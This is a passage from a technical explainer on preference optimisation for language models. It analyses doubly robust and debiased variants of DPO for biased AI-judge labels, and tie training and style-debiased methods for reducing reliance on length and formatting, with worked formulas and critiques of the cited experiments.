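$$\beta+\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}}+\frac{v}{n}+\Big\|\frac{\hat d}{d}-1\Big\|\cdot\big\|\hat g-g\big\|$$

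where $n$ is the number of pairs and $v$ measures the complexity of the model class. If either auxiliary model is right, the last term is zero, and the gap vanishes as the data grow and the penalty shrinks. The proof does not need the Bradley–Terry model. It does assume that the two recorded answers are independent draws from $d$, that the weights are bounded, and that the trainer fits $\hat d$ and $\hat g$ on separate data. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) relaxes Bradley–Terry differently, by keeping a reward function but leaving the link between rewards and preferences unknown.

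For the case where Bradley–Terry holds, Xu and colleagues derive a bound on DPO's loss of reward. The error in $\hat d$ is a separate term in this bound, so an accurate preference model cannot cancel it. They conclude that DPO is more sensitive to a wrong reference model, but the bound is an upper bound and may be loose. DPO's best margin depends only on the share of labels favouring each response, whichever reference model the trainer picks. With a flexible enough model, a poor reference model pulls the trained model's outputs towards its own but does not distort the implicit rewards.

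DRPO also still depends on the Borda count, even though it drops Bradley–Terry. In the earlier example, 60% of annotators put A first but B had the highest Borda count. If the dataset contains all three answers equally often, A beats a random recorded answer 57% of the time and B does so 63% of the time, so DRPO would favour B even with perfect auxiliary models. A different mix of recorded answers could reverse the order, as it could with DPO.

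### How much of DPO's simplicity survives

Before training, DRPO needs a preference model and a model of the recorded answers. If nobody knows which systems wrote the answers, Xu and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a language model on them. For HH-RLHF they used both the chosen and the rejected answers, which makes sense because both came from $d$. Training then repeats these steps for each pair, and again for the same pair in reverse order:

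1. Generate new answers to the prompt with the current model (three in the summarisation experiments, two in the dialogue ones).
2. Use the preference model to compare each new answer with a recorded one, and reinforce the answers in proportion to their predicted chance of winning.
3. Subtract the preference model's prediction for the recorded pair from the human label, multiply by the weight, and raise or lower the recorded answer's probability accordingly.
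4. Penalise departures from the reference model.

DRPO uses three models during training, compared with two for DPO. It doesn't need PPO's value network, and Xu and colleagues expect it to use only a little more compute than PPO. Switching from DPO is still a large change, because DRPO brings back a separate scoring model and text generation during training. Like DPO, DRPO uses the human labels on the recorded answers directly, but as a check on the preference model.

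The implementation also weakens the guarantee by clipping the weights. Xu and colleagues limit them to between 0.04 and 2.5 because weights on long texts can be enormous. In the two-answer example, the correct weight for B is 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. If the preference model predicts 0.5 for everything, capping that weight at 2.5 lowers the estimate from 0.65 to 0.60. Clipping would be harmless if the preference model were accurate, because the errors being weighted would average zero. Clipped DRPO therefore relies more on its preference model than the theorem implies.

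### DRPO's experiments

Xu and colleagues first tested the estimator on film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the labels, so the true preferences were known. Their wrong preference model output random numbers between 0 and 1, and their wrong reference model had not been fine-tuned on reviews. This table shows their results for a 7-billion-parameter model, converted to typical errors (the square root of the mean squared error). The quantity being estimated lies between 0 and 1.

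| Auxiliary models | 500 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 3,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.020 |
| Wrong preference model | 0.158 | 0.137 | 0.129 |
| Wrong reference model | 0.259 | 0.146 | 0.092 |
| Both wrong | 0.515 | 0.263 | 0.214 |

Having one correct model clearly helps. But when the preference model is wrong, the error barely falls after 1,000 pairs, whereas according to the theorem it should approach zero. Clipping probably explains this, even though the test used a high limit of 100.

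The DRPO experiments trained a 1-billion-parameter model on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. On TL;DR, DRPO beat both DPO and PPO at all three sampling temperatures tested. It also beat seven methods related to DPO, with win rates from 57.5% against ORPO, which needs no reference model, to 98.5% against IPO, which maximises preference over the reference model without assuming Bradley–Terry. All seven win rates are multiples of half a percentage point, so each probably comes from about 200 comparisons. The standard error for the closest result would then be about 3.5 points, so most of these leads are too large to be due to chance.

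The results may still overstate DRPO's advantage. In theory, IPO and DRPO maximise the same total preference, so DRPO's 98.5% win rate over IPO suggests that something went badly wrong in the IPO run. Xu and colleagues attribute the weak results of DPO and its variants to a wrong reference model, since it was trained on a filtered set of human-written summaries. Tuning could also be the reason, because they searched over settings for PPO but ran DPO and most of its variants with a software library's defaults.

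The results on HH-RLHF are closer. DRPO with a Bradley–Terry preference model won 57% of comparisons with PPO but was about level with DPO. A version with a more general preference model, which allows cyclic preferences, did best. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model's answers with those of the model before preference training. The conference slides, *Doubly robust alignment for LLMs*, include a score for plain DPO:

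| Method | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.1% | 83.9% |
| DRPO, general preference model | 84.8% | 86.4% |
| rDPO | 85.7% | 86.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 90.9% | 92.2% |

The last two are DPO variants designed for wrongly labelled pairs. Both match or beat DRPO here, and neither generates text during training. Xu and colleagues suggest that DRPO would improve with a preference model that also accounted for wrong labels, but they did not test this.

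### DB-DPO: many AI labels and a few human ones

DB-DPO addresses a different error, the bias in preference labels from AI judges. Developers often replace human annotators with an AI judge because its labels are cheap, but judges tend to favour longer answers, answers shown first, and text that resembles their own. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) starts with $N$ pairs labelled only by the judge and a smaller number, $n$, labelled by people. The judge then labels those $n$ pairs too, which shows where it disagrees with people.

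Let $\hat L$ be the judge's label, $L$ the human label and $m$ the margin of the first answer over the second. The DPO loss on one pair is $\ell(m,1)=-\log\sigma(m)$ if the label favours the first answer and $\ell(m,0)=-\log\sigma(-m)$ otherwise. DB-DPO minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{AI pairs}}\ell(m_j,\hat L_j)\;-\;\frac1n\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{human pairs}}w_i\big[\ell(m_i,\hat L_i)-\ell(m_i,L_i)\big]$$

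This is the DPO loss on the judge's labels, minus an estimate of how much those labels distort it. The human-labelled answers may have come from a different source, so the weight $w_i$ is the probability of both answers under the source of the AI pairs, divided by their probability under the source of the human pairs. With the right weights, the judge's part of the correction cancels the loss on the AI pairs on average, leaving the loss that human labels on those pairs would have given.

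In theory, the method again works even if one component is wrong. The judge can be badly biased if the weights are right, and if the judge always agrees with people, the correction is zero whatever the weights are. Xia and colleagues' bound on the loss of reward includes a term that depends on the judge's disagreement rate divided by $n$, so halving that rate halves the number of human labels needed to keep the term the same.

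DB-DPO keeps much more of DPO's simplicity than DRPO does. During training, it generates nothing and still uses only two models. The extra work comes before training, when the judge labels the human pairs and a classifier estimates the weights by learning to distinguish the two sources of answers.

### A correction without a lower limit

The logistic function satisfies $\log\sigma(m)-\log\sigma(-m)=m$, so the correction simplifies to

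$$-\frac1n\sum_i w_i\,(L_i-\hat L_i)\,m_i$$

A human label that agrees with the judge contributes nothing. One that disagrees contributes a term linear in the margin.

The table shows what happens as the margin of answer A over answer B grows for one human-labelled pair with a weight of 1.2, where the person chose A and the judge chose B. The last column omits the division by $n$.

| Margin | Loss on the judge's label | Loss on the human label | Difference | Added to the DB-DPO loss |
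|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.5 | +0.6 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 0.13 | 2 | −2.4 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 10 | −12 |

In plain DPO, the gradient from a human label preferring A shrinks from 0.12 at a margin of 2 to almost zero at 10, whereas in DB-DPO it stays at 1.2 at any margin. If the pair appears only in the human-labelled data, no other term in the loss counteracts this gradient, so a fully flexible model could lower the loss without limit by continually raising A's probability relative to B's.

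When the same comparison also appears among the AI pairs, the judge's labels can stop the margin from growing. Let $s$ be the judge's share of labels for A on the AI pairs, and let $c$ be the average of $L-\hat L$ on the human pairs. If the weights are 1 and the comparison is equally common in both sets, the loss is lowest where

$$\sigma(m)=s+c$$

With plenty of data, $s+c$ approaches the human preference, but in a small sample it can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, the judge might choose A in 90% of the AI pairs, while on ten human-labelled pairs people choose A nine times and the judge seven times. The corrected share would be 0.9 + (0.9 − 0.7) = 1.1. No margin gives a probability above 1, so the loss has no minimum.

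The same problem arises in a related method for image generators. In *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) average the judge's loss over all pairs, including the human-labelled ones, and show that the correction amounts to replacing the label on each human-labelled pair. To get the new label, they subtract the judge's prediction from the human label, multiply the difference by the ratio of total pairs to human-labelled pairs, and add the result to the judge's prediction. If people label 20% of the pairs, the multiplier is 5, so a judge's prediction of 0.7 and a human label of 1 give a training label of 0.7 + 5 × (1 − 0.7) = 2.2.

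Both papers avoid the problem in their proofs by assuming that rewards or margins are bounded. Training for a short time has a similar effect in practice. Xia and colleagues made one pass over the data and limited the weights to between 0.8 and 1.25. Neither measure bounds the loss itself, so longer training would need an explicit cap on margins or held-out human labels to decide when to stop.

Pham and colleagues also warn against training the judge on the human labels that later correct it. The judge may memorise those labels, in which case its disagreements with them shrink towards zero and the correction disappears, while the judge remains biased on other pairs.

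### Results with deliberately biased judges

Xia and colleagues tested DB-DPO with judges that had a known, deliberately added bias. For film reviews, the judge chose the first answer when the two answers' sentiment scores were close. For summaries, it favoured the longer one, and for dialogue, it favoured text it was more likely to generate. These judges agreed with the target labels 63–67% of the time.

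The "human" labels in these experiments came from a more accurate sentiment model for reviews and from Claude Haiku 5.5 for the other tasks, not from people. By default, they made up 20% of the training labels. The plain DPO baseline mixed the two kinds of label without correction, and an ideal version of DPO used only target labels. The win rates are against the untrained model for reviews, and against the dataset's own summaries or chosen answers for the other tasks.

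| Task | Evaluator | DPO, mixed labels | DB-DPO | DPO, all target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | Sentiment model | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | Haiku 5.5 | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries | GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue | Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue | GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

DB-DPO beat the mixed-label baseline in every comparison. It closed about half the gap to the ideal version on reviews and 29% to 41% on the other tasks. GPT-6 Luna was not used in training, so its judgments suggest that the gains don't come only from imitating Haiku's preferences. The 95% margins of error are about 1 point for reviews and summaries and 1.9 points for dialogue, which makes the dialogue gains uncertain. These margins don't include variation between training runs, because each result comes from a single run.

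Varying the share of target labels on the summarisation task suggests how many human labels the method might save. With 10% target labels, DB-DPO scored 73.4% according to Haiku, slightly above the 72.5% that mixed-label DPO reached with 30%. GPT-6 Luna rated the two models about equally. The comparison lacks a DPO run on the target labels alone. Discarding the judge's labels might work nearly as well as correcting them if more than a third of them are wrong.

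The weights for different sources of answers contributed little. Setting the estimated ratio to 1 lowered DB-DPO's score on summaries, as judged by Haiku, from 74.6% to 74.0%, which is within the margin of error. The small effect is unsurprising because the weights could only vary between 0.8 and 1.25. Correcting a large shift between human-labelled and AI-labelled answers would need weights far outside that range, so these results do not show that DB-DPO can do it.

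### The IPO-based companion

Debiased Identity Preference Optimization (DIPO), also from Xia and colleagues, applies the same idea to IPO. Like DRPO, it generates new answers throughout training, and it has the same target, with the AI judge as the preference model. It allows the human-labelled answers to come from another source. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a version of its estimator is as precise as possible for evaluating a fixed model, but this guarantee does not cover training a model.

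On summaries, DIPO raised the win rate from 65.6% for uncorrected IPO to 69.8% with Haiku as the evaluator, but lowered it slightly, from 67.7% to 67.0%, with GPT-6 Luna. DB-DPO, which takes less compute, did better than DIPO with both evaluators.

The DIPO+ variant adds a second term based only on the human labels. It reached 75.8% and 72.2%, but Xia and colleagues point out that the extra term also halves the effective KL penalty. An IPO run with half the penalty would show how much of the improvement came from the weaker penalty.

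### Confounded human labels

DRPO and DB-DPO both treat the human labels as ground truth. DRPO's $g$ is the observational preference, so its value for the lock-opening prompt is 0.27, not the adjusted 0.55. Perfect auxiliary models would only help DRPO estimate 0.27 more accurately.

DB-DPO could even make the model worse. Suppose an AI judge is shown the two answers but not which task they came from, and favours A 55% of the time. This would match the adjusted preference exactly, but DB-DPO would treat the judge's disagreement with the annotators as bias and move the model from 0.55 to 0.27.

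If the dataset records the task, a trainer could prevent this by multiplying $w_i$ by the context weight from the weighted version of DPO, which is 5 for labels from the helpful task and 0.56 for those from the harmless task. The average correction for the pair is then

$$0.1\times5\times(0.9-0.55)\;+\;0.9\times0.56\times(0.2-0.55)\;\approx\;0$$

so the judge's 0.55 would stand. If the judge had favoured A only 40% of the time, the same weights would have moved the model up to 0.55. Xia and colleagues do not test this combination, which needs the same overlap between tasks as any other weighting method. Without a record of the task, the trainer cannot compute the weights, and collecting more human labels in the same way would only make the model settle more firmly on 0.27.

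## How can DPO be kept from rewarding length, style and other spurious features?

Even perfectly randomised human labels can train a model to write long-winded answers, because length is a property of the answer itself. Corrections for length and style therefore change the training pairs or the loss so that training rewards a particular feature less. Whether a developer should use them depends on why labellers prefer longer answers.

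### Why longer answers win

Suppose the longer answer wins 70% of comparisons in the medical chatbot's data. This could happen in two ways, neither of which is confounding. Readers may like length itself, in which case correcting for it would override their preference. Or longer answers may simply contain correct information more often, and the training data then needs pairs that separate length from correctness.

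Length can also indicate which system wrote an answer. If readers don't know which system wrote it, the system affects their choice only through the text, so there is still no confounding. But if the dataset's creators assign labels according to the system, the system is a confounder because it affects the length and also directly affects the label.

One early correction works the same way in all these cases. As Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) note in *Style-Debiased DPO*, Park and co-authors (2024) added an explicit length margin to DPO. Such a margin follows from charging the model $c$ units of reward per token. If $|y|$ is the number of tokens, the best model for the reduced reward satisfies $r(x,y) = s_\theta(x,y) + c|y|$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and the loss becomes

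$$-\log\sigma\big(m + c\,(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)$$

If the two answers in every pair differ only in length, by 100 tokens, and the longer one is preferred 70% of the time, plain DPO gives it a margin of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. With a length penalty of $c=0.0085$ per token, the length term accounts for the whole preference and the margin is zero. But someone has to choose $c$, and the penalty is the same for padding as for a necessary warning about side effects.

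### When the author determines the label

In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) study a cheap way to build preference data without a judge. A larger model and a smaller one from the same family each answer every prompt, and the larger model's answer always counts as preferred.

Adjusting for the author would not help here. The label is certain once we know which answer came from the larger model, so backdoor adjustment over the two possible orders would give every comparison a preference of 0.5 and erase real differences in quality along with differences in style.

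Curci and colleagues calculate how well a single feature predicts the label. If the large model uses bullet points in a share $p_1$ of its answers and the small model in a share $p_2$, a rule that picks the answer with bullet points, and guesses when both or neither have them, is right with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_1-p_2|$$

Suppose the large model's answer is always the preferred one, and the large model uses bold text in 80% of its answers and the small model in 30%. Picking the answer with bold text, and guessing when both or neither have it, finds the preferred answer 75% of the time. Adding more prompts does not change this rate. Making both models use bold text equally often across the whole dataset offers little protection, because their use can still differ by subject. If the large model uses bold text in 90% of maths answers and 10% of coding answers, and the small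 model does the reverse, bold text predicts nothing overall, but its presence or absence identifies the preferred answer 90% of the time within each subject.

In their data, Qwen3-4B wrote a longer answer than Qwen3-0.6B for 82% of prompts, and Gemma 2 27B wrote a longer one than Gemma 2 9B for 87%. In a dataset that used many models and an AI judge, the preferred answer was longer in 55% of pairs. The OLMo 2 pairs had almost no length gap, but formatting still revealed which model wrote an answer. For two generator pairs, one of them from OLMo 2, a classifier that used only eleven formatting features of maths answers had AUROCs of 83% and 100%. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random preferred answer above a random rejected one.

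The table shows how much DPO improved each model's average score on seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Trained model | One generator pair (average of five) | The same generators, mixed | Nine generators | Many generators and an AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.55 | 0.79 | 1.45 | 3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 1.21 | 2.00 | 3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 2.64 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.52 |

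Mixing the original generators isolates the effect of diversity best, and it added only about 0.2 points on average. The nine-generator dataset did better, but it also used different models and ranked them by their scores on three of the evaluation benchmarks. The judged data gave by far the largest gains, probably because a judge evaluates the answers themselves and has answers from many generators to choose from.

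Models trained on a single pair also had about 27% higher reward accuracy during training than models trained on the judged data, but they improved less on the benchmarks. High reward accuracy can therefore be a sign that the labels are too easy to predict.

### How a spurious feature gains weight

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses DPO for a log-linear model, in which an answer's log-probability is a weighted sum of its features plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Let $\Delta$ be the winner's features minus the loser's, and let $\theta$ be the change in the weights since the start of training. The margin is $\beta\theta^\top\Delta$, so DPO becomes logistic regression on $\Delta$.

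For small margins, $\sigma(z)$ is close to $\tfrac12+\tfrac z4$. Setting the gradient of the loss to zero then gives

$$\Sigma\,\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu, \qquad \mu=\mathbb{E}[\Delta], \qquad \Sigma=\mathbb{E}[\Delta\Delta^\top]$$

With one relevant feature $c$, such as useful content, and one spurious feature $s$, such as length, the solution for the weight on length is

$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta K}\left(\mu_s-\frac{\Sigma_{cs}}{\Sigma_{cc}}\,\mu_c\right), \qquad K=\Sigma_{ss}-\frac{\Sigma_{cs}^2}{\Sigma_{cc}}$$

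Here $\mu_s$ measures how much longer winners are than losers on average, and $\Sigma_{cs}$ measures how strongly length varies with content. $K$ is the variation in length that content does not explain. Moya and colleagues call the contribution of $\mu_s$ mean spurious bias and that of $\Sigma_{cs}$ correlation leakage, and prove that either one generally makes the weight on length nonzero.

More data from the same source does not help, because $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are properties of that source and a larger sample only estimates them more precisely. Relying on length becomes harmful when the relationship between length and quality changes, for instance because users start asking for brief answers. Until then, it may even improve predictions.

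The theorem has an exception when annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and respond only to content that is also available to the model being trained. To the same approximation, $\mu_s$ then equals $(\Sigma_{cs}/\Sigma_{cc})\,\mu_c$, and the two contributions cancel. For example, let $\Sigma_{cc}=\Sigma_{ss}=1$, $\Sigma_{cs}=0.5$ and $\mu_c=0.4$. If $\mu_s=0.2$, the best weight on length is zero even though longer answers win more often. If $\mu_s=0.3$, length adds 0.27 to the margin for each unit of difference.

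Something else must therefore cause lasting reliance on length. Either readers reward length itself, or they reward aspects of quality that the model's features only partly capture, so length provides extra information about them. Moya and colleagues rule out the first explanation by assuming that preferences do not change when only spurious features change.

Reliance on spurious features can also fade during training. The first gradient step is proportional to $\mu$, so length gains weight immediately if winners tend to be longer. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, where annotators respond only to relevant features, the weight on the spurious ones rises early in training and then drifts down, but does not reach zero by the end. DPO often makes only one pass over the data, so training might stop while that weight is still high.

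### Ties with random winners

One remedy, tie training, adds pairs of equally good answers that differ only in spurious features and picks each winner at random. The DPO loss function doesn't change. If half the training pairs are ordinary comparisons in which the longer answer wins 70% of the time, and the other half are ties with the same difference in length, the longer answer wins 60% of the time overall. If the answers differ only in length, the reward margin DPO learns for the longer one, which equals its log-odds of winning, falls from 0.85 to 0.41.

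The general result follows from the formula for $\theta_s$. Let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary comparisons and $T$ the average squared length difference in the ties. Random winners make the ties' average difference zero, and their content is identical, so mixing them in multiplies $\mu$, $\Sigma_{cc}$ and $\Sigma_{cs}$ by $\alpha$. The unexplained variation in length changes from $K$ to $\alpha K+(1-\alpha)T$. Therefore

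$$\frac{\theta_s\text{ with ties}}{\theta_s\text{ without ties}} = \frac{\alpha K}{\alpha K+(1-\alpha)T}$$

With equal numbers of ties and comparisons and $T=K$, the weight on length halves. Doubling the length differences in the ties quadruples $T$ and reduces the weight to a fifth of its original value, so a few ties with large differences can reduce it as much as many ties with small ones, though it never reaches zero. When there are several spurious features, Moya and colleagues' theorem adds a condition that rules out badly designed ties.

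Ties do not weaken the preference for content in this model. The equation for its weight is the same as before:

$$\Sigma_{cc}\,\theta_c+\Sigma_{cs}\,\theta_s=\frac2\beta\,\mu_c$$

Without ties, each unit of content adds 0.67 to the margin in the example with $\mu_s=0.3$. This amount rises towards 0.80 as the weight on length shrinks.

Moya and colleagues tested tie training with a small neural network that had no information about which features were spurious. When they reversed the spurious correlations, accuracy was about 25% without ties and 70% with them. They then trained a language model to choose between synthetic hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while details such as lobby size were correlated with quality only in the training data.

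| Link between spurious details and quality | DPO | DPO with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Removed | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Reversed | 64.2% | 86.7% |

A model that ignored the spurious details should do equally well in all three tests. The model trained with ties did better when the link was reversed than when it was removed, which may mean it had learned a weak preference for the opposite details.

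### Choosing which ties to add

Some ties are more useful for training a model than others. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, point out that similar methods for reward models use many extra pairs, which increases the computation needed for training. One of those methods, from Kim and co-authors (2025), uses counterfactual augmentation to reduce length bias. A reward model fits the same logistic loss to differences between features, so the algebra of ties applies to it as well.

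If a tie has margin $m$ and each answer wins half the time, the derivative of its average loss with respect to the margin is $\tfrac12\tanh(m/2)$. This is zero when the model is indifferent, and its size approaches ½ when the model strongly prefers one answer. The best ties push the model strongly in a direction that reduces its reliance on spurious features. Calculating that direction requires the curvature of the loss and a measure of that reliance.

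The cheaper rule is to keep the ties with the largest absolute margins. Moya and colleagues prove that, if the spurious differences follow a particular Gaussian distribution, no other rule that sees only the margins gives a larger expected reduction in reliance, to a first approximation. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a model with DPO on the ordinary comparisons.
2. Create ties by changing the spurious features of preferred answers.
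3. Calculate the model's margin on each tie and keep the ties with the largest absolute values.
4. Choose a winner for each of these ties by a coin flip.
5. Train a new model from the original starting point on the comparisons and the selected ties.

They tested the rule on Llama-3.2-1B with 5,000 comparisons and 2,000 candidate ties, running each experiment with three random seeds. The hotel task resembled the earlier one. Each hotel's quality also had a component the model could not see, and the spurious details tracked overall quality, so they contained information unavailable elsewhere. In the emoji task, the safe answer always won and usually contained more blue diamonds than the unsafe one.

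| Test | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest margins | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, link reversed | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Hotels, link removed | 85.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| Emojis, link reversed | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |
| Emojis, link removed | 77.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |

Without ties, the hotel model scored only 30.5% when the link was reversed. Selection clearly beat random choice. In a single run with the larger Qwen3-4B, selection raised reversed-link accuracy from 27.2% to 62.6% on hotels and from 63.4% to 71.1% on emojis. In the emoji task, removing the shortcut with all 2,000 ties lowered accuracy on data like the training set from 96.1% to 92.6%.

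Selecting ties does not necessarily save computation. Training once on all the comparisons and ties uses 7,000 pairs and gave the best results on the shifted tests. Selecting 500 ties requires a first training run on 5,000 pairs, scoring 2,000 ties, and a second run on 5,500 pairs. Selection makes more sense when a developer has already trained a model and noticed a problem, or when people need to check each tie before it is used.

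Training an existing model further with ties was less reliable than retraining from the original starting point. Moya and colleagues measured reliance on spurious features as the average squared margin between versions of an answer that differed only in those features. On hotels, this was 27.4 before adding ties and 0.5 after retraining with all 2,000 ties. Continuing to train the existing model instead raised its accuracy with the link removed from 73.4% to 86.9%, but also raised its reliance to 32.8. A model can therefore become more accurate on shifted data while still relying on the shortcut.

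### Reversing pairs that differ only in style

Style-debiased DPO (SD-DPO), from Yamamoto and Kawahara, is designed for teaching a model new facts. The model first trains on text that contains the facts, then on pairs in which a reference answer is preferred to the model's own. The label therefore depends on the answer's source, as in the data from Curci and colleagues. SD-DPO finds style-only pairs in the existing data and reverses their labels.

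The rejected answers are the model's own, and many are already correct. An AI judge rated about two thirds of them correct on QuALITY, a set of questions about stories, and 85% on AToKE, a test of facts that change over time. Plain DPO lowers the probability of these correct answers because their style differs from that of the reference answers.

Let $p$ be the share of pairs in which the rejected answer is factually wrong. SD-DPO trains on these as usual, but reverses the other pairs and gives them weight

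$$w=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

When training starts, every margin is zero, so pairs with equal weight pull equally hard. If the style difference is the same in every pair, the factual pairs pull towards the reference style with total strength $p$, and the reversed pairs cancel this by pulling the other way with total strength $(1-p)w=p$. If a third of rejected answers are wrong, each reversed pair has a weight of one half. Random labels would not cancel the factual pairs' initial pull.

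The cancellation holds only at the start of training. Suppose the margin on a factual pair is $F+S$, where $F$ comes from the facts and $S$ from style. As the model learns the facts, the gradient from these pairs shrinks, while the reversed pairs keep pushing $S$ down. For a given $F$, the loss is lowest at $S=-F/2$, so long training would make the model favour its own original style. Yamamoto and Kawahara acknowledge that their guarantee applies at the start, and they limit training.

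| Method | QuALITY | AToKE |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 56.2% | 88.5% |
| Plain DPO | 56.5% | 73.8% |
| SamPO, which corrects for length alone | 57.3% | – |
| SD-DPO | 59.2% | 98.2% |

The QuALITY figures are each method's best score during training, which overstates the performance of all the trained methods. SD-DPO scored 58.0% at the end of training. Over three seeds, its best scores averaged 58.6% with a standard deviation of 1.75 points, so an improvement is likely, but its size is uncertain. The AToKE result comes from one seed, but the gap is large, and plain DPO also hurt performance with two other base models.

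The evidence that reversal itself produces the gain is weaker than Yamamoto and Kawahara suggest. They report that removing reversal lowers QuALITY accuracy from 59.2% to 55.8%, but the run without it used twice the learning rate. At that higher rate, the full method scored 56.6%, which is 0.8 points above the run without reversal. A better argument is that plain DPO without the style-only pairs never scored more than 0.6 points above the starting model in nine combinations of filter and learning rate.

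### Does the edit leave quality unchanged?

Tie training assumes that the two answers in a tie are equally good. This is true by construction in the experiments, where the formula for a hotel's quality ignores lobby size and building age, although a real traveller might prefer a recently renovated building. Likewise, deleting the diamonds restores the original text exactly. Ordinary edits rarely change only a spurious feature. Even the example of a tie in Moya and colleagues' first paper compares a short hotel description with one that adds a detailed list of amenities, which many guests would find useful.

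The log-linear model can be used to work out what happens when shortening an answer also removes content. Suppose ordinary pairs have unrelated differences in content and length. Each difference averages 0.4 in the winner's favour, and its square averages 1. There are equally many ties, in which the answers differ in length by 1 and the shorter one always lacks a fixed amount of content.

| Training data | Margin per unit of content | Margin per unit of length |
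|---|---|---|
| No ties | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Ties with identical content | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Ties whose shorter version lacks 0.5 units of content | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Ties whose shorter version lacks 1 unit of content | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Faulty ties reduce the model's reliance on length even more than clean ones, so they would look better on a test of length bias alone. But they also reduce its reliance on content. Small errors do little damage, since a loss of 0.1 units would lower the margin for content only from 0.80 to about 0.76.

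Selecting ties by margin could make this problem worse. A model that has learned to value content will have a large margin on a tie whose edit removed something important. If 100 of 2,000 ties (5%) are faulty and all 100 have margins large enough to be selected, they will make up 20% of the 500 selected. The published experiments could not have shown this effect, because their edits never changed quality.

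SD-DPO relies on a judge instead of an edit, and counts a rejected answer as correct if the judge scores its factual agreement at 0.5 or higher out of 1. An answer that is mostly right but contains an error may pass. SD-DPO then reverses the label, which trains the model to prefer the flawed answer to the reference answer.

Both methods are limited by how accurately they measure quality, so better measurement would help both. A reply in the discussion of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* accepts this limit. If developers build ties using a careful but imperfect assessment of quality, training can reduce reliance on cruder signals but cannot correct errors in the assessment.

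*Selective Tie Learning* (Liu et al., 2025) avoids editing by taking two answers written for other prompts and treating them as a tie for the current one. Neither answer addresses the question, so the method needs no list of spurious features. But the answers differ in content, so the theory of tie training doesn't cover them, and one may happen to be more relevant than the other.

Developers can check edits by showing readers the original and edited versions in random order and asking which they prefer. About 200 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting a 60:40 preference. An even split would be reassuring, but a preference for the longer version could mean either that the edit removed something useful or that readers like length. To tell which, developers need a measure of quality other than preference. For the medical chatbot, a doctor could check that both versions contain the same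 facts and warnings, and patients could each read one version, chosen at random, and then answer questions about what to do.
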